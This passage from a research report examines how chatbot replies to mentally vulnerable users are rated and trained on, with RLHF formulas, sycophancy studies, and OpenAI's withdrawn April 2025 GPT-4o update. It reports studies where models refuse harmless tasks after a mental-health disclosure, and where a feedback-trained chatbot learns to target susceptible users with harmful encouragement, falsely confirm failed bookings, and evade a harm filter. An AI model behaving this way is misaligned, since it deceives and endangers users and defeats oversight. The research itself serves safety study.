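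The simulated users also had instructions to provoke failures. Weilnhammer and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on the risk, partly because real patients vary much more than the 30 profiles do. That seems doubtful for ordinary use, since most people are not steering the chatbot toward a harmful reply.

To check the judge, 27 doctors made 488 ratings of single exchanges. Their ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.49 and with one another's at 0.41. Because the doctors disagreed so much, even a judge that matched their shared opinion perfectly would correlate with a single doctor at only about 0.64, the square root of 0.41.

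By that standard, the judge did fairly well. But none of the ten doctors who named a specialty was a psychiatrist, and nobody told the doctors which vulnerability the user was supposed to have. They knew only what a single message revealed about the user, so their ratings cannot confirm that a reply was worse for someone with psychosis than for anyone else.

The doctors found the simulated messages realistic, rating them 4.15 out of 5 on average. Microsoft paid for the doctors' ratings and employs one of the lead researchers, but its chatbot, Copilot, was not tested.

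### LLM judges and clinicians on suicide risk

The clinicians in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* agreed with one another much better than these doctors did. Four LLM judges using the same scoring guide matched the clinicians' majority verdict at 0.77 to 0.82, about as closely as the clinicians matched one another. But of the 106 ratings where the clinicians' consensus was "high potential for harm", the best judge caught 90 and the worst 82, so even the best missed 15%.

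The judge in *TherapyGym* (2026), a test of therapy chatbots, raised more false alarms. It caught 61 of the 71 violations that experts had marked, but it also flagged 68 that they had not, so more than half of its flags were wrong. Its developers wanted this balance because they consider a missed violation much worse than an unnecessary flag. That is sensible if a person reads the flagged chats, but less so if a flag automatically ends the conversation.

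In the suicide-risk study, the clinicians also rated the simulated users as mostly realistic portrayals of people with mental-health problems (median 4 out of 5) but only somewhat realistic in how they wrote (median 3). Some clinicians complained of repetition. The researchers had scripted how openly each user would talk about suicide, but the clinicians' impressions matched the script only 36.5% of the time, so it is hard to tell how the judges would cope with people who hide their intentions, the hardest group to recognise.

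The clinicians' estimates of suicide risk matched the level the researchers had scripted in 149 of 208 ratings and were lower in 53 of the other 59. Either the simulated users didn't convey the danger or the clinicians missed it, and nobody can find out which because the users were invented.

All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company behind the test, and trained together on the scoring guide, so clinicians from elsewhere might agree less. The study shows that the judges can reproduce these clinicians' verdicts, but it does not show that a chatbot with good scores keeps anyone safer.

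### Harms that depend on a person's history

Researchers who invent users can include only the vulnerabilities they think of. *From Lived Experience to Insight* (Chandra, Naik and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 283 people who had lived with mental illness and felt that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. It sorted their accounts into 19 chatbot behaviours, 21 effects on the user and 15 kinds of context, such as medical history, current mood and a lack of social connections.

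John and Leah, composite characters each based on several people's answers, show why context needs its own list. Both receive a harmful suggestion from a chatbot while upset. John is restless but coping, and the advice to express his anger directly makes him doubt the chatbot's reliability. Leah is struggling with her body image, and the advice to "regain discipline" leads to physical harm.

Several of the harms depended on the user's past. One participant was upset by examples that closely resembled their own bad experiences. Another said a chatbot had given potentially harmful diet plans to someone with an eating disorder. A third had heard noises at home, and the chatbot suggested that past schizophrenia might be the cause. This participant, whose doctor had diagnosed only a mild condition, began to distrust their own senses. An outsider would need to know the person's history to see the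 danger in most of these replies. Participants also reported an unwanted sexual message and a condescending remark about someone's religion, which an outsider could object to without knowing the user's history.

The survey included only people who had had a bad experience, so it cannot show how common such harm is. Participants also decided for themselves what had caused the harm. Participants reported that about half of the incidents had interfered with daily life, and that in 7.6% of them the effects lasted up to a year or more. Researchers who write user profiles could check their profiles against the list of contexts to see what they have left out.

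### Getting worse without an unsafe message

Even an evaluator with a user's full profile may miss harm that builds gradually. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that most tests score one reply, or the end of a short scripted dialogue, while people can deteriorate over hundreds of exchanges without one overtly unsafe message. The paper compares focusing on dangerous outputs to running an alcohol programme that treats only people who already have jaundice.

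Suppose Mara talks to the chatbot every night for two months. It is kind and always suggests that she rest. By the end, she is staying up until 3 a.m. and no longer answers a friend's messages. A rater could approve every reply, because the harm comes from how much time the conversations take and what they replace.

The simulations by Weilnhammer and colleagues partly support the argument. The chatbots' behaviour became more concerning as conversations went on, and did so fastest when the simulated user had mania or psychosis. In several hundred conversations, the researchers also replaced the first seriously concerning reply with a calmer one and let the conversation continue. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's replies scored about 0.4 points lower on the ten-point scale than in the original version, a small but lasting improvement.

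Another result counts against a strong version of the argument. The average score of the separate exchanges correlated at 0.87 with the score of the whole conversation, so a judge who read the exchanges one at a time would usually have reached a similar verdict. Harm that no single exchange revealed was apparently uncommon in this test. But the conversations lasted only ten turns, which is too short for a slow decline, and the users were simulated, so the test couldn't measure effects such as lost sleep.

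Even a longer transcript would not fully show the evaluator a user's condition. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* points out that two people can write similar words while one is agitated and rigid and the other is calm. Some of the patients at highest risk say the least, and some patients who sound detached from reality are no danger to themselves or anyone else. The paper recommends asking people after a conversation how certain they feel, whether they would consider contrary evidence and how strongly they want to continue, and then tracking their sleep and behaviour. It also proposes linking patients' health records to the chats they agree to share.

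Outsiders can misjudge a reply even when they recognise the user's condition. The scoring criteria in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) penalise a chatbot for bluntly contradicting a delusion, because the user may look for more evidence to defend the belief. Many outsiders would probably approve of such a reply.

### Missing a risk or overriding a competent adult

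An outsider can miss the danger to a vulnerable user, as a rater who didn't know Aisha's circumstances would. An outsider can also treat a competent adult as incapable, as the chatbot that attributed the noises to schizophrenia may have done, since it had no way to know whether they were real. More information about users helps prevent the first mistake but can make the second more likely.

In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, Yildirim (2026) tested how language models respond when a user mentions a mental-health condition unrelated to the request. The models used software tools to carry out tasks, some of them harmless. On the harmless tasks, GPT-5.2 scored 62.3% when it had no information about the user. Adding a bland self-description with a job and hobbies lowered the score to 55.7%, and adding the sentence "I have a mental health condition" to that description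 lowered it to 51.9%. Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 59.5% to 50.7% and then to 44.6%. Refusals of harmless tasks also became more common.

Most of the drop came from the bland description. The disclosure had a modest further effect that was not reliable across all models. But a company that encourages people to disclose their problems for safety should check that disclosing them does not lead to worse service.

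Refusals can hurt the people they are meant to protect. One participant in the survey by Chandra and colleagues asked for ways to reduce anxiety, got a refusal without a proper explanation and became more anxious. For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed example refusals to 21 mental-health professionals and 32 people who used chatbots for mental-health support. The professionals' average rating was 4.07 and the users' was 3.64, on a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). The groups were small and opinions varied widely, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

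Both groups together expected the refusals to have better effects in the long term (4.07) than in the short term (3.49). An angry thumbs-down after a refusal is therefore weak evidence that the refusal did lasting damage. It may also be a fair complaint about how the chatbot refused. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* likens an abrupt refusal to a therapist walking out of the room, and cites research linking ending psychotherapy early to worse outcomes. It is still unknown whether the same holds for chatbots.

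A chatbot often doesn't have to choose between helping and leaving. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) distinguishes refusing harmful help from refusing to engage with the person. People who disclose suicidal thoughts are typically expressing distress, not asking for dangerous information, so a chatbot can withhold such information and keep talking with them.

Some disagreement about caution would remain even if evaluators knew everything about the user. According to *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026), a chatbot that overrides what people want undermines their autonomy and may drive them away or teach them to get around its restrictions, but one that simply complies abandons its duty of care. Clinicians in *SAFE-Teen* still disagreed about how to balance different approaches to safety after two training sessions. Jafari and colleagues suspect that their psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm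 because they tolerated different levels of risk and held different views on how directive a chatbot should be.

### When a user's own report should count for less

A user's report deserves less weight when the user's condition impairs the judgment the report depends on. Someone with a delusion can't reliably say whether a chatbot was right to confirm it. While Allan Brooks believed he had made a mathematical discovery, his approval of ChatGPT was no evidence that it was helping him. Mania can make a reckless plan feel sound, and a person in a suicidal crisis may welcome a chatbot's agreement that nothing will improve.

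Evaluators should give a user's account less weight only on the questions that the user's condition affects. A person with a delusion may still report accurately that they have not slept, that a reply frightened them or that a refusal left them feeling abandoned. An evaluator who discards everything the person says loses some of the best evidence of harm.

This reason for discounting a report is easy to abuse. A company could dismiss complaints as symptoms, and relatives could dismiss a decision they dislike in the same way. A diagnosis alone is therefore not enough to discount a report. *Adaptive Capitulation* treats vulnerability as something that arises in a situation, not as a fixed trait. On that view, an evaluator needs evidence about the person's present state, such as several nights without sleep or a belief that no evidence could change. Mara's sick leave and isolation make bad advice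 more harmful to her, but they are no reason to think she is wrong about her brother. Disagreement with the evaluator cannot count as a symptom either, because then no user could show that the evaluator was mistaken.

Independent evidence offers some protection. Relatives notice changes that users miss, as reports to the Human Line Project suggested, but they may be involved in the quarrel themselves. People who have recovered from a similar illness could also help by pointing out when a protective reply would feel insulting, much as in-group raters helped to judge posts about their own group.

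Under Coyne's distinction between knowledge and authority, giving someone's report less weight as evidence also does not entitle the evaluator to make that person's decisions. A chatbot with good reason to doubt a user's account can decline a specific dangerous request, explain why and suggest somebody to talk to, while leaving the user's other choices alone.

Evaluators can check whether they were right to set aside users' views by asking those users again after the crisis. If most still object once they are well, the evaluators were probably too quick to override them. This check is incomplete because some people will never regain insight or will not want to answer, but without it an evaluator who overrides too many people may never find out.

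## What a model learns from each kind of judgment

A rater's mistake in a test produces a wrong number, but the same mistake in training changes what the chatbot writes to everyone who sends a similar message.

### From votes to scores

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the standard formula, known as the Bradley-Terry model. It turns the scores of two replies, A and B, into the probability that a person prefers A:

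P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

This is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 5 gives 99.3%. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the result, so a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other replies to the same message.

To fit a reward model, the developer has it score both replies, then adjusts it so that the formula gives a higher probability to the person's choice. Over many similar comparisons, the gap between the scores settles where the formula's probabilities match the share of votes each reply won. If people pick affirming replies 62% of the time, the affirming reply ends up scoring about 0.5 higher.

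Each training record contains a message, two replies and a choice. Suppose a crowdworker who doesn't know about the sick leave reads Mara's message about her brother and picks an affirming reply over one that asks a few questions. The reward model learns to score affirmation higher for messages like Mara's, and the chatbot then learns to write affirming replies to them. Some of the people who send such messages will be as isolated as she is. The record doesn't show that the crowdworker was missing a fact, so the developer can't tell this choice from one made by a rater who knew everything relevant.

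The record usually leaves out how strong the preference was, too. Lambert describes how Meta used preference strength when training Llama 2, so that a strong preference counted for more than a slight one. Meta dropped this for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements.

### A worked example

Suppose that an affirming reply gains 0.5 in approval from every user, compared with a questioning reply. It therefore wins about 62% of comparisons. It also raises the welfare of 95% of users by 0.1 and lowers the welfare of the other 5%, who are vulnerable, by 5. The average change in welfare is

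0.95 × 0.1 − 0.05 × 5 = −0.155

A reward model trained on the users' own choices scores the affirming reply 0.5 higher, although that reply makes users worse off on average. Being able to recognise vulnerable users doesn't change the model's preference, because those users approve of the reply as much as everyone else does.

Now suppose that bystander raters make the choices. They like the affirming reply as much as users do, unless they notice that it would harm this particular user, in which case they score it 5 lower than the questioning reply and almost never pick it. Say they notice 60% of the harm, the rate at which lay raters spotted endorsement in Chi and colleagues' study. Among vulnerable users, the affirming reply then wins

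0.6 × 0.7% + 0.4 × 62% ≈ 25%

of comparisons. Among all users it wins about 60%, barely less than before. The table shows how far ahead the affirming reply ends up in each case. Welfare has its own scale, so only the signs in the last row are comparable with the others.

| Who chooses | Reward model can't tell the groups apart | Can tell: score for the 95% | Can tell: score for the 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
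| Users | +0.50 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| Bystanders who notice 60% of harm | +0.42 | +0.50 | −1.08 |
| The same, with false alarms for 14% of the other users | +0.09 | +0.15 | −1.08 |
| Bystanders who notice all harm | +0.37 | +0.50 | −5.00 |
| Actual change in welfare | −0.155 | +0.10 | −5.00 |

If the reward model can distinguish vulnerable users from other users, bystanders need to notice only about 20% of the harm for the affirming reply to lose among vulnerable users. If it can't, the affirming reply wins even when bystanders notice every case of harm, because a vote records which reply won but not by how much. A loss of 5 for one user counts no more than a slight preference for another. In this example, affirmation lowers average welfare once more than about 2% of users are vulnerable, but it keeps winning the vote of bystanders who notice all the harm until about 20% are.

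False alarms bring the first column closer to the right answer, but they do so by making the reward model more cautious with everyone. With enough false alarms, the 95% would lose a reply that helps them.

Bystanders could notice harm that the reward model can't detect if, for instance, the company showed them a user profile that isn't in the chat. More often, bystanders and the reward model have the same text. If that text contains no sign of vulnerability, the bystanders notice none of the harm, and their votes produce the same +0.50 as the users' own.

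### How training enlarges a small preference

The chatbot's training then increases the effect of these differences. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of the process in which the developer rewards high scores but penalises the chatbot for moving too far from its original behaviour. With two possible replies, the result is

new odds of affirming = old odds × e^(β × score difference)

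where β is the strength of the training. Suppose the chatbot starts by affirming half the time. With a score difference of 0.5 and β = 10, it ends up affirming 99.3% of the time. With the 0.42 from bystanders who notice 60% of the harm, it affirms 98.6% of the time, so their better judgment has almost no effect on what users receive. Real training is less tidy than this, and the change is small if the chatbot already gives nearly everyone the same kind of reply.

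Shapira and colleagues also work out when reward models favour agreement with a user's false belief. This depends on the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing reply, averaged over pairs of replies. A few agreeing replies that raters almost unanimously reject can therefore outweigh many narrow wins, even if raters usually prefer agreement. But in the worked example the harm depends on the user, and a reward model that can't distinguish users pools their votes first, so this can't happen.

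To measure how often reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake, researchers took factual questions in which the user hints at a wrong answer and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers had a chatbot write several replies and kept the one with the highest score, it agreed with users more often on those questions and less often on the rest. Reward models therefore mostly favour correction on factual questions like these, but nobody can build an equivalent answer key for a personal dispute such as a quarrel with a brother.

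### Agreement in the preference data

The idea that human preferences cause sycophancy is several years old. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) took 15,000 pairs of replies from data Anthropic had collected to train helpful chatbots. They had GPT-4 compare the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and used the results to predict which reply people had preferred. The predictions were right 71.3% of the time, about as often as those of a large reward model trained on the same data.

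Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently one of the best predictors of which reply people chose. Truthful replies were also more likely to be chosen. No feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.24, half the difference in the worked example. Under the formula above, strong training could still turn a difference of that size into habitual behavior in the model.

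The people who made these choices fall between the report's two main categories. They were paid, but they had talked to the chatbot themselves, so some may have been rewarding agreement with their own opinions. In a separate test, Sharma, Tong and colleagues used true bystanders. They wrote 266 messages, each stating a common misconception, and had crowdworkers choose between a persuasive reply that agreed and a helpful one that explained the mistake. The researchers expected the crowdworkers to be more reliable because they did not necessarily hold the misconception. The crowdworkers mostly chose the correction, but less consistently as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access, so on the hardest ones they were partly judging which reply sounded better.

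The reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot, had a similar weakness. It scored the agreeing reply above a bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. The researchers then had a deliberately sycophantic chatbot write 4,096 replies to each of the hardest misconceptions and kept the one the reward model scored highest. About 75% of the replies they kept were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% when a perfect judge chose, so the reward model often selected a sycophantic reply when a correct one was available.

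This reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. In another test, using it to choose the best of up to 32 replies reduced two kinds of sycophancy, although a version prompted to value truth did better. During Claude 2's actual training, it increasingly praised work that users said they liked and repeated more of their mistakes. But it was already sycophantic when that training began, which suggests that the reward model was not the only cause.

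*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 open models on multiple-choice questions at successive stages of training. Every model that had only learned to predict text moved towards an answer suggested in the question, and moved further if the suggestion came from a professor than if it came from an unreliable source. These models largely kept their answer when a user objected without giving a reason. All the versions with further training abandoned correct answers more often than the originals did.

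Some of those versions were trained only on example answers, before any preference data, so preference data can't be the only cause even of giving in to objections. The models were small, and Yao and colleagues studied facts, not emotional support. But their results suggest that even a company with perfect raters would start from a chatbot that tends to go along with what it reads, and would need ratings that discourage this.

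### Learning which users will approve

A chatbot trained on user approval can also learn to treat some users differently from others. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using other language models to simulate users. They trained a small version of Meta's Llama 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings over several rounds, with a method that needs no separate reward model.

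In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or violence, and approved if it encouraged them. The chatbot almost never encouraged them before training, but within a few rounds it did so routinely and sometimes added practical advice. In another setting, a travel-booking tool failed without the user seeing the error, and the chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through.

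Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only 2% of users approve of encouragement. The chatbot received a short background for each user, which made the 2% sound gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others sound independent. It learned to encourage the 2% and give everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned to do this when the backgrounds used cues other than gullibility.

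This complicates the worked example, where telling users apart best protected the vulnerable ones. Suppose 98% of users score a harmful reply 2 lower than a good one, and 2% score it 2 higher. A reward model that pools all the scores rates the harmful reply about 1.9 lower on average, so the chatbot avoids it with everyone. A reward model that can identify the 2% rates the harmful reply 2 higher for them, so the chatbot favors it with those users. Information about users therefore helps when someone else judges what is good for them, but it can be dangerous when the users most at risk approve of the harmful replies.

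The researchers tried to correct the users' ratings by having GPT-4o mini judge each conversation and removing those it classified as harmful from the training data. This often reduced the bad behaviour, but no version of the filter worked consistently. In one case, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned instead to talk users out of travelling, for instance by asking if they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. Mixing in as much as 75% conventional safety data did little.

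Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language gave almost no warning. The trained chatbots often scored about the same as the original, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores did not differ. A bystander who sampled ordinary conversations would have found just as little cause for concern.

The researchers designed these simulated users to approve of harmful replies, so the experiment shows what training does if a few real people approve of such replies, but it can't show how many would. Williams and colleagues cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead real evaluators about factual and programming questions. Outside raters can therefore be fooled too, but a chatbot usually has no information about who will rate it, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. A user's messages, however,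 reveal what that user wants to hear.

### What OpenAI saw before the April 2025 update

Five months after that study, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that it soon withdrew. OpenAI later wrote that the new model flattered people and also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

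OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, safe and in line with the company's rules. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. In what it calls an early assessment, OpenAI says it believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift.

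A small change in the weight given to user ratings can reverse what the chatbot learns, even if every user and rater gives the same judgments as before. Suppose the main signal scores an affirming reply 0.3 lower than a less affirming one, while user ratings score it 0.5 higher. If the ratings have half the weight of the main signal, the total is −0.05 and training makes the chatbot slightly less affirming. If the weights are equal, the total is +0.2 and training makes it more affirming.

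Before release, the company had three kinds of evidence about how the model behaved:

| Evidence | What it indicated |
|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed sets of questions | Generally good results, but none of the tests that could stop a launch measured sycophancy |
| A trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Experts who chatted with it | Some felt that it was slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style |

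The experts came closest to identifying the problem, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing, even though OpenAI had discussed the risk of it in GPT-4o for some time. The company's formal safety tests helped little because they mostly covered what a malicious user could do with the model, and these users were not malicious.

The release finished on a Friday, and by Sunday OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. User feedback, which had contributed to the problem, also helped expose it. A small trial may have included too few upset users for OpenAI to notice, or people may have enjoyed the flattery until they compared experiences.

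The episode is the clearest public case of user ratings making a widely used chatbot behave worse. It is weaker evidence about harm, because OpenAI reported how the model behaved and not how its users fared. OpenAI also didn't break down the model's behavior by type of user, so it is unknown whether the model flattered susceptible people more than others, as the simulated chatbot did.

### A preference model that is nearly indifferent

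Reward models at the leading companies reflect more than what users like. *Who's in Charge?* analyses real conversations and also tests a reward model about the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The researchers had another Claude model invent 3,600 conversations in which the user, for example, asks the chatbot to confirm a dubious belief or make a moral decision for them. They kept the 360 most likely to draw a disempowering reply, meaning one that confirms the belief or makes the decision. A reply could instead decline, ask for the user's consent or bring up the user's own values.

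Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each conversation, and the model that had generated the conversations labelled the replies. The researchers then picked the reply that the reward model scored highest out of 2, 4 and so on up to 32 candidates. If the reward model favoured disempowering replies, they would become more common among the picked replies as the number of candidates grew, but their share did not change substantially.

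By contrast, users gave above-average ratings to real conversations with this kind of potential. The reward model therefore seems to reflect little of any preference users have for such conversations, and no preference for the alternative. Training a chatbot on it would leave the chatbot's habits roughly unchanged.

However, a flat average can hide opposite effects. Shapira and colleagues found that reward models scored agreement higher on some questions and correction higher on others. If the same happened here, the two effects could cancel out. The conversations were also artificial, and the labels were noisy. Two replies with identical advice sometimes got different labels because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". Nobody measured whether that phrase makes any difference to the user, either.

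### Raters who disagree with themselves

All of these methods assume that a vote expresses a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, checked how consistently people rated the same or similar material in two public datasets. One person scored the same exchange, in which a user says hello and the chatbot offers help, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Another gave a request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems a harm score of 100, and gave much the same request in different words a 0.

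If such votes were random, they would do limited damage, because they would shrink the preferred reply's lead in the reward model without reversing the ranking. Suppose 30% of the votes in the worked example were coin tosses. The affirming reply would win 58.6% of comparisons instead of 62%, and its lead would shrink from 0.50 to 0.35.

In a dataset where 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were, the less consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half, so the inconsistent ratings were not random. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of requests. Since average ratings rose, most of these flips were presumably from harmless to harmful. A company that keeps everyone's votes may therefore be training its model on labels that miss harms, while believing that they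 reflect majority opinion.

The consistent raters may not have been right. Someone who marks every alarming request at 100 will look perfectly consistent, and this alone could produce some of the link between consistency and severity. The consistency measure also used only seven pairs of similar requests. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or discounting inconsistent raters would improve a reward model. They found no demographic or psychological trait that predicted who would be inconsistent, so a company can't screen such people out in advance and would have to show raters the same items more than once to identify them.

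Raters can be consistent and agree with one another but still all be wrong. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that people who work under the same conditions may share a bias, and that quality checks based on agreement won't remove it. These checks also won't remove errors that raters make because none of them can see a relevant fact.

### How the two kinds of error differ

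Bystander raters make mistakes mainly because they lack information. A chatbot trained on their judgments can learn to be too agreeable when they miss harm, and to withhold helpful comfort or advice when they see harm that isn't there. Users, however, seldom complain that a reply was too kind to them, so training on their ratings mostly pushes a chatbot towards agreement and penalises the caution that some of them need.

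A bystander who learns about a user's illness or isolation can notice more of the danger, and a reward model given the same facts can learn to treat that user differently. Training on users' approval, by contrast, can teach a chatbot to use those facts to find the people who will welcome a harmful reply. The chatbot can also influence the rater directly, because the rater is the user it is talking to. Shapira and colleagues suspect that chatbots become more sycophantic when people rate replies to their own messages than when independent raters judge them, because people reward agreement with their own mistakes. They have not tested this.

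For many conversations, though, a company would get the same result from either kind of judgment. When the danger depends on facts the user leaves out and the damage comes weeks later, the bystander and the user will both prefer the pleasant reply. A company that compared the crowdworker's vote with Mara's would find that they matched.

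## Ways to bring users' outcomes into training data

When the crowdworker and Mara both prefer the reply that harms her, the company gains nothing by collecting more votes from either of them. It needs a judge who can foresee the harm, or information about what happened to her afterwards. Researchers have proposed several ways to get one or the other and tested some of them.

### Deciding what a rater's answer is for

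Coyne describes three roles for raters: extension, evidence and authority. In extension, raters apply the designers' own standards to cases the designers have no time to judge, so the designers may overrule any answer they dislike. Raters who supply evidence can report on either a fact or a community's beliefs. When a representative group has authority, the designers accept its decision even if they disagree.

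Raters in each role would answer a different question about harm. Raters who extend the company's judgment would ask whether the reply to Mara breaks its rules on relationship advice. Raters who supply evidence would ask whether the reply will leave her worse off. Raters with authority would decide what chatbots may say about cutting off a relative, provided their idea of harm is reasonable. A company that only asks "Is this harmful?" gets a mixture of answers to all three questions and can't separate them later. Coyne suspects that such vague instructions partly explain why agreement among raters is often poor.

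The raters' role also affects how a company should choose and check them. Removing raters who disagree with the designers makes sense if their job is to extend the designers' judgment, but defeats the purpose if their own judgment is meant to be the authority. Low agreement is a warning sign when raters report a fact, but should be expected when they represent a public that is divided.

Coyne's main advice is to split annotation into separate dimensions, each with its own raters, instructions and way of combining answers. He would let designers decide on tone, for example, but have a representative group decide how chatbots handle political controversies. Applied to Mara's conversation, the split might look like this:

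| Question | Role | Who could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tone too familiar? | Extension | Raters trained on the company's style rules |
| Does the reply present guesses about her brother as fact? | Evidence | Trained raters or a tested LLM judge |
| Was she worse off a month later? | Evidence | Mara, people close to her, and records such as her sleep |
| How hard should chatbots push back when someone wants to cut off a relative? | Authority | A representative group of the public |

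No rater can answer the third question from the text, even after recalling their own experience or reading Mara's profile. The split also leaves open how much each answer should count in the final score. Coyne replies that any single score already contains such a weighting, and that designers can use the same three roles to decide who should set it. He cites evidence that rating separate aspects works better than giving one overall rating, but he does not test the full scheme.

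### Labels from users, and who pays attention

ChatGPT sometimes shows users two replies to their message and asks which they prefer. These users know more about their question than a hired rater would, but they have no reason to choose carefully. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) propose a way to estimate which users do choose carefully.

The two replies come from different models, A and B, and people generally prefer A. If a fully attentive user picks A with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η picks it with probability

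P(picks A) = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

A user with η = 0 chooses between the two options at random, and one with η = 1 is fully attentive. If a fully attentive user would pick A with probability μ = 0.74, and someone picks A 62% of the time, that person's η is 0.5. An algorithm alternates between estimating each user's attentiveness and estimating how attentiveness is distributed among all users, until the estimates settle. The company then drops the labels of the least attentive users.

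Cai and Li tested this on 400 simulated users who made 50 choices each, with a reward model making the attentive ones. Dropping the least attentive fifth raised the trained model's win rate against its original version by 1 to 6 percentage points in the four main comparisons. But when the models are closely matched, 50 choices are too few to estimate one person's attentiveness precisely. For the user who picks A 62% of the time, the 95% interval for attentiveness runs from 0 to 1.

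The method also treats unusual preferences as carelessness. Suppose reply A affirms the user, reply B asks questions, and most people prefer A. A user who has learned to distrust flattery and picks B 60% of the time gets an attentiveness of zero, so the company discards their choices. Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users, which would help only if the company could recognise these users. Even if Mara had been paying attention, she would still have picked the reply that harmed her.

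Meta has trained a chatbot on real users' reactions. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, built a reward model that predicts which replies users will mark with a heart, as they do for about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. They combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more hearts, but it had scored lower on helpfulness and safety in earlier tests. Too much weight on hearts also taught the model to end conversations with "Bye! Sending Love!"

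The team chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in the second week. That is evidence that hearts predict continued use, but people who depend on the chatbot also keep using it.

### Feedback once the outcome is known

A rating given at the end of a conversation depends on how the rater expects things to turn out, so a chatbot can raise the rating by making the rater too optimistic. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore collects feedback after showing the evaluator a simulated outcome, a method called hindsight simulation.

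The main test simulates an online shop. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution, for example, but only the chatbot can see the specifications. After the chat, the customer buys one of three televisions or leaves. The customer gives feedback immediately in the standard version, but in the hindsight version first learns whether the purchase meets the requirement. The language model Llama 3.1 70B played the customer, simulated the outcomes and supplied the preferences. Each task had 10,000 training comparisons.

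Liang and colleagues also scored how well the customer did. An unsuitable purchase scores −1 and no purchase scores 0. A suitable purchase scores the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid, for a maximum of 1. With immediate feedback, a small Llama 2 model reached a satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the customer's actual result averaged −0.71. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction was 0.41 and the customer's result rose to 0.18.

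The researchers then had 200 people shop with chatbots based on Llama 3, using replies written in advance:

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual result (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

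A company that looked only at the first row would have had no reason to prefer either chatbot. But the training used no real outcomes, and the people in the test did not actually receive a television. Liang and colleagues simulated the outcomes because exposing people to real consequences is costly and ethically difficult.

A simulator can look up whether a television has 8K resolution, but it would have to guess whether Mara's brother writes back. Liang and colleagues point out that a chatbot can't influence that guess if the simulator never sees the conversation. This removes one incentive to mislead. However, a simulator that always predicts relief after a family break would still train the chatbot to recommend one.

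Hindsight can also be incomplete. In one failure, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the chatbot mentioned only a $950 model, although a $770 one would have met the customer's needs. The customer learned that the purchase was suitable but not that a cheaper one existed, so they had no reason to complain. Mara is in the same position because she will never find out what a better reply would have led to.

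### Clinicians who set the standard

Clinicians have seen how similar situations turned out for their patients, so they can bring some knowledge of outcomes into training without anyone following up with the chatbot's users. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary-care practitioners contributed to an update of GPT-5. Their work included writing ideal replies, analysing the model's replies, rating the safety of replies, and advising on the general approach. The ratings covered more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations.

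| Subject | Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, rated by experts | Fall in non-compliant replies compared with August's GPT-5, estimated by OpenAI for real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 39% | 65% |
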